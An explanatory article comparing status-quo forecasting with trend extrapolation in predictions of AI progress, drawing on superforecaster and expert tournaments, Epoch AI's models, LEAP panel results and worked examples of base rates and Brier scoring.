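# Status-quo forecasting and trend extrapolation in predictions of AI progress

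## Two habits of forecasting

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) tend to start from either the status quo or a past trend. Some forecasters start from how things stand today, or from how often comparable changes have happened before, and depart from that only for a good reason. Others measure how fast AI has been improving and assume that rate will continue. Generalists with strong records of forecasting world events tend to expect little change, and many AI specialists tend to extend the trend, but the two groups overlap and plenty of people use both approaches.

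In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how people make forecasts and how they could make better ones, asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly world championship of high-school mathematics. Only the top twelfth of contestants get gold, according to *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025). The median answer among superforecasters, who are generalists with top scores in forecasting tournaments, was 2035. Among domain experts it was 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, as the institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

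Both groups predicted too late a date, though the specialists were somewhat closer. Luck can explain a little of the error. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, argues that those five happened to be no harder than problems AI systems could already solve. But a harder set of problems would probably have delayed the gold by only a year or so, since several AI systems got all 42 points at the July 2026 Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The two medians also don't show how the forecasters arrived at them. An AI expert may have reached 2030 by extending a curve, by asking colleagues or by instinct, so the two groups should not be equated with the two habits.

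### The people

Generalist forecasters answer questions across many fields, and their standing comes from their scores, not from expertise in the subject. The best of them are called superforecasters. The term comes from a series of tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015, in which five university teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts from crowds of volunteers. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe the approach of their team, the Good Judgment Project, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on more than 500 events, from pandemics to changes of leadership. One question, released in September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The project won by a wide margin every year, and after the second year IARPA stopped funding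 the other university teams, according to *The Superforecasters* in the magazine Luckbox.

At the end of each year the project gave the name "superforecaster" to the top 2% of its volunteers. One year's ranking could reflect luck, but Mellers and colleagues found that the superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year. Luck cannot explain this, because people who reached the top by luck would be expected to fall back towards the average the following year. The project also put superforecasters into elite teams with one another, which may account for part of their lasting accuracy.

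The same research suggests that superforecasters do not simply dislike change. How often forecasters revised a forecast predicted their accuracy better than any other behaviour the project measured. A forecaster who starts from the status quo and revises often may end up far from it.

It is less certain how widely this skill applies. The tournament questions covered events months to a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and most concerned geopolitics. Hadshar notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is only limited evidence that superforecasters keep their advantage in technical fields such as AI, over long ranges, or on events unlike those of the past.

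Domain experts work on the subject of the question. The Olympiad forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters. The rest were experts on the various risks, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes them as typically coming from academic departments, research labs or think tanks. Specialists in AI were a small minority. Hadshar counts nine of them on the question of when an "advanced AI" would exist, compared with more than thirty superforecasters. A group that small may have relied on the same few sources, so its median deserves less weight than the phrase "AI experts" suggests.

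Some domain experts also build models that calculate a date or a level of capability. For example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train an AI system with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The assumptions in such a model are easy to inspect, but somebody still has to choose them, and a modeller who expects spending to flatten out will get a later date from the same model than a colleague who expects it to keep growing.

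### Base rates, trends and an invented series

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In the simplest examples, nobody disputes the reference class. Mellers and colleagues, for instance, give the yearly risk of death from a terrorist attack in the United States from 1970 to 2007 as 1 in 3.5 million. Choosing a reference class for an AI gold medal is much harder. It could be famous challenges in AI, confident promises about AI, or tests on which AI scores had already been climbing for several years, and each would probably give a different base rate.

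Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from a reference class, and the inside view when they predict from how the particular case works. For the Olympiad, the inside view includes such things as how developers train their systems, how much they spend and which kinds of problem AI systems still can't solve. AI Impacts lists using the outside view among the practices associated with good forecasting. The Good Judgment Project trained its volunteers to consider several reference classes before anything specific to the event.

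A status-quo forecast, or no-change forecast, is a prediction that the present level or state will persist. Trend extrapolation is a prediction that a measured rate of change will persist. Either can come from the outside view or the inside view. For example, a forecaster might look up a hundred quantities that had doubled three years running, find that most of them grew strongly in the fourth year, and forecast strong growth. That forecaster is using the outside view to predict a trend. An engineer who knows that the training data are about to run out may use the inside view to predict no change.

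Suppose a measure of AI performance has stood at 10, 20, 40 and 80 in four successive years, and we want to forecast the next year's value. A no-change forecast is 80. The yearly increases were 10, 20 and 40, an average of about 23.3, so adding the average increase to 80 gives a forecast of about 103. A forecaster who instead expects the measure to keep doubling every year would predict 160. The measure's doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at a constant growth rate, is one year.

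| Rule | What stays constant | Next year | Five years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | The level, 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Constant increment | A rise of 23.3 a year | 103 | 197 |
| Constant doubling | A doubling time of one year | 160 | 2,560 |

All three rules assume that something stays the same, but each holds a different thing constant. "Trend extrapolation" can refer to more than one method, since the forecasts of 103 and 160 both extend a trend in the same four numbers. The choice of rule matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. The doubling forecast is twice the no-change forecast after one year and 32 times as large after five.

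The damped trend lies between these two. It is an extrapolation in which the projected growth shrinks with each step ahead. If the growth rate in the example halves every year, from 100% to 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%, the series continues 120, 150 and about 169. Damping lets a forecaster use a trend without assuming it will last forever, but the forecaster has to specify how quickly it fades.

Some real extrapolations rest on fewer than four data points. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy observed that computers had passed humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should pass humans at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's account of the subject in the age of AI, reports that listeners took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, and says that it now looks conservative. The forecast was good, but it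 is poor evidence for extrapolating from two points, because anyone can draw a line through two points and nobody keeps a list of the times this failed.

### Keeping score

Debate among forecasters has not settled which habit to trust. The XPT gave participants four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither specialists nor generalists changed the other group's views much. The remaining method is slower, which is to record the forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known.

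For a probability the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that doesn't counts as 0. Mellers and colleagues use the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would be ousted from Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. Take a forecaster who gave this a 40% chance. Assad stayed, so the score is (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16. Had he fallen, it would have been (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. Lower is better and zero is perfect, while a person who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for both possible answers, staying and going. On a yes-or-no question that doubles every score, here to 0.32 and 0.72, and leaves the ranking of forecasters as it was.)

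A score of 0.16 can be judged only by comparison with other scores. Suppose, for illustration, that one ruler in ten falls across a long list of similar questions. A forecaster who gives 40% every time will average 0.18. Someone who knows nothing about the countries and predicts that every ruler will stay will average 0.10, and someone who looks up the base rate and gives 10% every time will average 0.09. The 40% forecaster would beat a rival who averages 0.20, but would still do twice as badly as the person who only looked up the base rate.

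Forecasts need to be compared with simple rules as well as with other people's forecasts, because simple rules are often hard to beat. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which experts predicted political outcomes worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known outcomes, which on its own might have suggested that both were good. But the Forecasting Research Institute also scored a no-change rule and a rule that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters beat neither. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. How well a simple rule scores therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions, and a no-change forecast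 will score well on a list full of coups and wars that never happen.

Forecasts of quantities need a different measure, usually the size of the error, and the ranking of forecasts can depend on how that error is measured. Suppose the invented series reaches 130 next year. The constant-increment forecast of 103 is too low by about 27 and the doubling forecast of 160 is too high by 30, so the constant-increment forecast is closer in absolute terms. The doubling forecast is closer in proportional terms, because 160 is only 23% above 130, while 130 is about 26% above 103. Proportional error is usually the fairer measure for anything that grows by doubling, because the last and largest values dominate an absolute measure.

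A single result is weak evidence that a forecasting habit is flawed. Events that are correctly given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in every 43 cases, and the Olympiad result could have been one of them. Stronger evidence would be a series of such surprises, all in the same direction.

### The question

Which habit, then, has done better for fast-moving technologies, over what distance, and for which kind of outcome?

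Trend extrapolation suits some technologies better than others, because some fields have progressed more smoothly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that longer-term progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular. The XPT participants who underestimated progress in AI, however, overestimated progress in green hydrogen and direct air capture of carbon dioxide. A general rule of predicting faster progress for all technologies would have made their hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts worse.

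Nearly all the evidence is short-range, which is a problem because the forecasts people care about most are long-range. A superforecaster's record comes from questions that resolve within a year or so. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all human cognitive work, may take decades to resolve, so forecasters may learn that a method was wrong too late for the knowledge to be of much use. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback on accuracy among the reasons ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such subjects badly.

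A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers score AI systems, is a much narrower outcome to forecast than AGI or a change in the economy, and people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree widely about the rest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median date for AGI was at one point around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. Both follow AI closely, but according to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think rising benchmark scores mean for progress towards human-level AI. Erdil could keep his date even if every benchmark forecast came true on schedule.

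## How far the two groups really differ

The XPT asked both superforecasters and AI experts about the spending and technical progress behind AI training. Epoch AI estimated similar quantities by extending historical trends, and Hadshar compares the three sets of numbers. The experts' forecasts are much closer to the superforecasters' than to Epoch's, whereas the stereotype implies that experts would forecast much faster growth than superforecasters.

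### Spending and efficiency

Epoch's numbers are the default inputs to its Direct Approach model, which calculates when AI might transform the economy. One input is the yearly growth in what developers will pay for their largest training run, the computation that produces an AI system. Another is algorithmic progress, the yearly improvement in training methods that lets developers get the same result with less computation. The model measures this progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 0.21 a year means that methods become about 1.6 times as efficient each year.

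| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91.4% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Spending growth over five years at those rates | 4.3- to 26-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.3- to 2.4-fold |
| Yearly algorithmic progress, in orders of magnitude | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
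| Median year for transformative AI, from Epoch's model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

At Epoch's rates, the cost of a training run would grow from $60 million to between about $260 million and $1.5 billion in five years. At the superforecasters' rates, it would grow to between $82 million and $101 million. The experts' highest growth rate was well above the superforecasters' highest, but only a little over half of Epoch's lowest. For algorithmic progress, the experts' range just overlaps the bottom of Epoch's, and the superforecasters' range is entirely below it. (Hadshar gives Epoch's range as 0.35 to 0.75 in one place, which would put both groups below it.) Hadshar finds that spending growth contributed most to the differences between the model's dates, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

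Because so few AI specialists answered these questions, Hadshar's "experts" are everyone in the XPT who was not a superforecaster. About two-thirds were specialists in AI or in risks to humanity generally, and the rest were experts in other fields. A group of only AI specialists might have given higher rates.

The table also exaggerates the gap with Epoch. The XPT spending rates are averages for 2024 to 2050, and spending could not grow at Epoch's highest rate for that long. If the cost of a $60 million training run grew by 91.4% a year, it would exceed $1,000 trillion after 26 years, roughly ten times what the world now produces in a year. A forecaster could therefore expect very fast growth until 2030 and still give a low average. Epoch also drew on research that came out after the XPT closed.

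The forecasts for 2024 were also cautious, and they don't have the problem of the long average. The superforecasters' median for the largest training run of 2024 was well below Epoch's estimate for 2023, and the experts' median was the same as Epoch's estimate for the year before. Neither group forecast growth close to 34% from Epoch's starting point, though the forecasters didn't have Epoch's estimate and may have started from a lower figure.

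### The forecasters' reasons

Each XPT team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and status-quo forecasting and trend extrapolation often appear in the same team. One team reported that its main disagreement on spending was between people who started from the cost of present projects and added "a modest multiplier", and people who followed Cotra in expecting fast growth until it reached limits such as technology companies' budgets. That team's median forecast was relatively low. Hadshar quotes the summaries by team, so readers can't tell from them whether a superforecaster or an expert made a particular argument.

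The people who expected little growth had evidence for their view. One team noted that the cost of training had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another looked at an older trend, which would have put the cost of the largest experiment of 2021 at between $200 million and $1.5 billion, while OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Continuing that trend would have meant a $200 billion experiment by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies. If a trend has already overestimated costs by a factor of 40 or more, it's reasonable to give the recent level more weight.

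Some forecasters used the inside view to reach low numbers. They pointed out that Meta and Google were cutting costs, that better chips would make the same computation cheaper, and that developers were running short of text to train on. One team concluded that OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than DeepMind's model Chinchilla. Others used the inside view to argue for faster growth, because rich companies were competing to sell AI products and governments might one day fund an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

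The question about efficiency shows how easily "base rate" and "trend" can come to mean the same thing. Forecasters had to predict how far training methods for image recognition would improve on the efficiency of AlexNet, a system from 2012. By May 2019, the last update available, the improvement was 44-fold. One team called 44 the "status quo" and a doubling every 16 months the "base rate", and most of its members then extended the doubling. Another team calculated that if efficiency rose 44-fold in seven years, it should rise another 8.7-fold from 2020 to 2024, for a total improvement of 382-fold, and reach 9,768-fold by 2030.

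Other forecasters drew the opposite lesson from the past. One team argued that such fast growth is hard to sustain and usually reverts to the mean, but acknowledged that the technology was young enough for the growth to continue. A member of another team noticed long periods in which the published record had not improved and gave that team's lowest forecasts. All of these forecasters took the outside view, but they disagreed about whether the relevant past was the growth rate of this series, what usually happens to fast-growing series, or the gaps between improvements.

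### A larger panel

LEAP is a better comparison because it includes many more people who work on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years, with five or six questions a month on subjects from benchmark scores to electricity use. The fourth survey covered AI research and development (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

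Every question comes with rules for deciding the answer, and the institute pays extra for accurate forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Participants also see background information and past values before they answer, which helps people who don't know the subject but may bring the two groups' forecasts closer together than if each group had to find its own starting point.

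The experts who agreed to take part differed somewhat from those the institute invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about the risks of AI, made up 28% of the respondents but 14% of the invitees. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of the respondents but 18% of the invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences and found that their main results barely changed.

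On questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, superforecasters and experts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of forecasts. Superforecasters predicted less progress in 26% and more in 4%. With only 60 superforecasters, the survey could easily miss small differences, so the groups did not necessarily agree exactly in that 69%. But the average gap was small. Murphy and colleagues' measure implies that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

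One of the largest differences was over self-driving cars, which provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in late 2024. The median expert predicted 20% by 2030 and the median superforecaster 8%. The superforecasters' lower figure fits the stereotype, but it is still about 30 times the starting level. The share would have to double roughly every 15 months for six years to reach 8%, and about once a year to reach 20%. Both groups were predicting rapid exponential growth, far from the status quo.

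The spread within each group was also much wider than the gap between them, so knowing that someone is a superforecaster would tell you fairly little about their forecast. On the same question, the middle half of the experts gave central forecasts from 10% to 40%, while the middle half of the superforecasters ranged from 3% to 25%. Superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about the future sales of drugs discovered with AI. Their median forecast was that such drugs would bring in 45% of the revenue from recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for the experts.

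Forecasts differed even less between kinds of expert. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on each question and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or about 8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. There was no sign that economists were more sceptical than people in the industry, although groups of about 70 people are too small to rule out modest differences.

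Experts on the panel also disagree about trends, much as the XPT teams did. Some who predicted high scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, noted that the best score had been rising by about five points every couple of months. Others thought the fastest progress was over and scores were nearing the flat top of an S-curve. One expert, discussing the general speed of progress, cited measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. They suggested that the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, was growing 4- to 10-fold a year, which would mean tasks of weeks or months by the late 2020s. Experts who expected slow progress often cited the supply of energy or a lack of good training data.

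The two groups can agree and both be wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both underestimated progress in a contest on AI benchmarks that began in 2021, as they did in the XPT. Their agreement does mean that the panel is poorly described as cautious generalists against trend-following experts. Experts expect more progress on average, but the difference is modest and many individuals don't fit the pattern.

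### The gap with company leaders

Leaders of AI companies disagree with the LEAP panel far more than panel members from different professions disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues report that these leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Most of the LEAP experts rejected dates that early.

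The panel's answers to one question show the difference. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI systems outcompete any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. On average, experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. These are forecasts of a vote, so they don't mean that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. An expert who was certain of the 23% share would give the same answer as one who thought it was only the most likely share.

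Some of this gap may come from how the predictions were made. Company leaders choose what to predict and when to say it, and they have products to sell and investors to persuade. They may also know about systems that outsiders haven't seen. If that were the main explanation, people in the AI industry should have expected faster progress than the other experts did, but there was no clear sign that they did. This evidence is limited because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

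### Which past, and how fast a change

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), report that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and that everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert. Because the institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, the project can't show how far superforecasters and experts usually differ. It is useful because the participants spent eight weeks working out why they disagreed.

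The two groups disagreed about which past cases AI resembles. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. This is also an outside view, but its reference class is species instead of technologies or decades of ordinary history.

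The concerned group also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* commented that someone who predicts that things will go on as before can point to the historical record, while someone who predicts a break with it has to explain why the future will be different. The concerned group may therefore have used longer arguments because their position required them, rather than because they preferred theory. Another reader replied that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable, since most long and complicated arguments about the future turn out to be wrong.

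Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

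So the sceptics seem to have expected slow change mainly in AI's effects on the world, and much less in its capabilities. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical capabilities to have severe effects, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Those arguments might explain a delay of decades, but they are less convincing for the 350 years between 2100 and 2450. The institute says the gap needs more research.

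### Sorting forecasts by method

Grouping forecasts by method is more useful than grouping them by forecaster. Some generalists extrapolate trends, or at least give forecasts that are hard to reach any other way. The superforecasters who expected self-driving cars' share of trips to grow 30-fold belong with the trend forecasters on that question, whatever they did on others.

Some academics and other subject experts refuse to extend a trend because they doubt it measures the right thing. A mathematician on the LEAP panel pointed out that gifted students solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions, can take up whole careers. Someone with this view can accept that AI scores at the Olympiad will keep rising and still expect little change in research mathematics.

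Modellers such as those at Epoch extend trends, but they don't always believe the result and may discount it heavily. Epoch says that the output of its Direct Approach model illustrates what a well-informed extrapolation would predict and shouldn't be taken as its authors' overall view.

The same person can also use different methods for different parts of a question. When Hadshar put the XPT superforecasters' inputs into Epoch's model, it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked superforecasters directly how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, their median answer was 3.75%. For experts, the two figures were 65% and 16%. The forecasters had never endorsed the model, and they may have doubted that enough computation would produce such growth. But the world economy has never grown by anything close to 15% in a year,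 so a forecaster who starts from that record will give a low probability even after predicting decades of growth in the inputs.

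## The case for starting from the status quo

People tend to be too optimistic about their own plans, even when they know how similar plans turned out. The AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, describes two experiments that found this. In one, people who planned exactly where, when and how to do their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In the other experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. They also told the researchers that they had finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past.

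The students could have forecast well by looking at their own record and ignoring their plans. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people make such errors because they neglect how comparable cases turned out. In *Superforecasting* (2015), a book about the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner recommend starting from comparable cases and then adjusting for the specifics of the present one. The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they think of. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for AI forecasting systems, includes the same advice, to stop "a vivid but unrepresentative story" from dominating the forecast.

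Developers also write a preference for the status quo into their instructions for AI forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, which are programs that use a language model to answer forecasting questions. It has given its own bots much the same prompt since 2024. Before giving a probability, a bot must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The prompt also includes advice that good forecasters lean towards no change, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) uses a modified version of the prompt that keeps this line. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that the advice applies especially when people or organisations have to agree. If a treaty needs four governments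 to sign, and each independently has a 70% chance of signing by the deadline, the chance that all four sign is only 24%.

The success of bots with the Metaculus prompt is weak evidence for the advice. One of them won the tournament in early 2025. In the next quarter, Metaculus gave the same prompt to all 42 of its bots. The one using OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96 entrants, while the one using the older GPT-4o came 82nd. Metaculus concluded that the model matters more than the prompt.

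### From past cases to a probability

A forecaster who starts from the status quo can still assign some probability to change. The encyclopedia entry *reference class forecasting* describes three steps: finding a class of similar past cases, working out how often each outcome occurred, and comparing the present case with the class. If the question has a deadline, the forecaster also has to scale the rate to the time left.

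Suppose we want to estimate the chance that a prime minister will lose office in the next three months, and 5% of comparable leaders lose office in a typical year. The chance of staying in office for a year is then 95%. That means staying in office for four quarters in a row, so the chance for one quarter is the fourth root of 0.95, or about 98.7%. This leaves about a 1.3% chance of losing office in the quarter. In general, if the yearly chance of losing office is p, the chance over t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t.

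Dividing 5% by four gives 1.25%, which is nearly the same, but this shortcut becomes inaccurate for high rates and long periods. Over ten years, a yearly chance of 5% becomes 40%, while multiplying by ten would give 50%. A yearly chance of 20% becomes 89%, while multiplying would give an impossible 200%. The forecast should also fall as time passes without the event. If the prime minister is still in office after two of the three months, the chance for the last month is about 0.4%.

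The formula assumes that the event is equally likely at any time, which is wrong for events with a schedule. No AI system could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in a month when there was no Olympiad. The formula also gives estimates that are too low when the underlying chance is rising. If AI systems get better at mathematics every year, a rate taken from earlier years will understate their chance of gold next year.

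The last step is to adjust for the specifics. Suppose the prime minister's coalition partner threatens to leave, and that such threats are four times as common before a leader falls as at other times. A 1.3% chance is odds of about 1 to 77. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 77, or a probability of about 5%. A forecaster who read only the news about the coalition might have said 30%. The news is evidence that the leader is in trouble, but starting from the base rate keeps the estimate much lower.

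A participant in the Good Judgment Project published a real example in 2012, in *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*. The question was how the United Nations' food price index would change in September of that year. The index had moved by 3% or more in four of roughly the previous twelve months, so a change of less than 3% had about a two-thirds chance. The forecaster treated rises and falls as equally likely, then moved ten percentage points of probability from falls to rises because of a drought in the United States.

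| Change in the index | First forecast | After adjusting for the drought |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 3% or more | 15% | 20% |
| Rise of less than 3% | 30% | 35% |
| No change after rounding | 10% | 10% |
| Fall of less than 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Fall of 3% or more | 15% | 10% |

The index rose by less than 3%, and only three of the nine forecasters did better. A single result can't show that the method works, but the example shows how small the adjustment was. The drought was important news, yet it moved the chance of a rise only from 45% to 55%.

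### Why the status quo wins tournaments

Most questions in ordinary tournaments resolve as No. In the Metaculus bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions did, and Metaculus reports a figure of 70% for its site's main feed. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses 113 questions from the same tournament, of which 88 (78%) resolved as No, so its figure isn't separate evidence.

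A forecaster who knew only that 80% of the answers would be No could have given 20% to every question and earned an average Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for always saying 0% and 0.25 for always saying 50%. Knowing the base rate therefore gives a large advantage over always saying 50%, but being certain that nothing will change loses nearly half of that advantage.

One reason for so many Nos is the way people choose questions. They tend to ask about whatever is in the news, and a possible change makes news long before it happens, if it ever does. *Raising the forecasting waterline* gives the example of whether Marine Le Pen would cease to be a candidate for president of France before 10 April 2012. The question was not absurd, since her party regularly reported trouble collecting the endorsements that a candidate needs. But this had kept its candidate off the ballot only once, in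 1981. Few people who start a presidential campaign give up before the vote, and the forecaster started from that low rate and looked for evidence strong enough to raise it. (The forecaster scored well on the question, but gave the credit to being French.)

Deadlines also make a forecast of no change more likely to be right. A forecaster may be right that a deal will be signed or a minister will resign and still get the question wrong because it happens a month late. A story about how a change could happen makes the change easier to imagine, but each extra step is another chance for delay.

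The advantage doesn't seem to come from scoring rules that favour caution, as some rules have rewarded the opposite. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Sempere and Lawsen examine a rule that multiplies a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's lifetime in which they took part. If the event happens, the question closes early and the first few days' forecasts determine the whole score; otherwise they count for only a small part of it. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise runs for a year. To get the best expected score, a forecaster would have to answer about 74% during those two weeks.

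However, "no" and "no change" aren't always the same. In the second season of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters had to say whether the number of registered Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 before April 2013. The count was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day, and it passed that level about six months early. Several forecasters on one team had given this only a 75% chance. As *Raising the forecasting waterline* points out, anyone who stayed near 90% in the last weeks was allowing a one-in-ten chance that the conflict would suddenly stop and the refugees go home. The status quo was a war that produced more refugees every day, so a forecaster who expected it to continue should have predicted a higher number. For many measures of AI progress, the status quo is also continued change.

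A tournament also counts every question equally. Someone who gives a 2% chance to each of fifty events, one of which happens, will have an average Brier score of about 0.02, which is close to perfect. The score would be the same even if that one event mattered more than the other forty-nine put together. This is a limit of the score, since the 2% forecasts were exactly right. A forecaster can therefore have a good average score while giving almost no warning of the most important changes.

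### Generalists against specialists

The case for generalists rests partly on evidence that people with deep knowledge of a subject don't regularly beat them. The best-known evidence is Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which crude statistical extrapolation outdid the experts. Tetlock collected predictions over about twenty years from 284 people, including political scientists, economists, journalists and government officials. Zucker notes in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* that Tetlock also found the more famous experts less accurate. Zucker uses Tetlock's work to argue against reflexively predicting that nothing will happen, because the best forecasters held definite views and changed them as evidence came in.

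Research on experts in other fields supports the same conclusion. Columbia University's Tow Center cites a review of 136 studies that compared statistical formulas with expert judgment in fields such as medicine, business and criminal justice. The formulas were at least as good about 90% of the time and much better about 40% of the time. This is a reason to count past cases instead of trusting an expert's impression of the case at hand, but not to ignore the details of that case, because a formula for predicting which patients will recover uses details about each patient.

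Neither body of evidence compares specialists with skilled generalists. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, written for the research consultancy Arb, technicalities (an online pseudonym) and Yagudin (2022) reviewed every study they could find that did. Yagudin excluded *Expert Political Judgment* because nobody had yet identified skilled amateur forecasters when Tetlock did the research. The reviewers were 99% confident that top forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but they found surprisingly few studies on whether they beat experts. In the best of these studies, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and its unpublished results gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%.

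The reviewers also corrected a popular claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secrets. AI Impacts repeats a more careful version, in which the Good Judgment Project as a whole beat a prediction market of analysts by 25 or 30%. In a prediction market, people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the group's forecast. The project's winning forecast came from a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and relevant expertise, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The researchers chose this formula after they knew the outcomes, though several others came within 2% of its accuracy.

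Much of the advantage seems to have come from the formula. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of their forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The formula drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as the superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The analysts may not have been experts on the questions they answered, either. A commenter on the Arb review pointed out that a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble.

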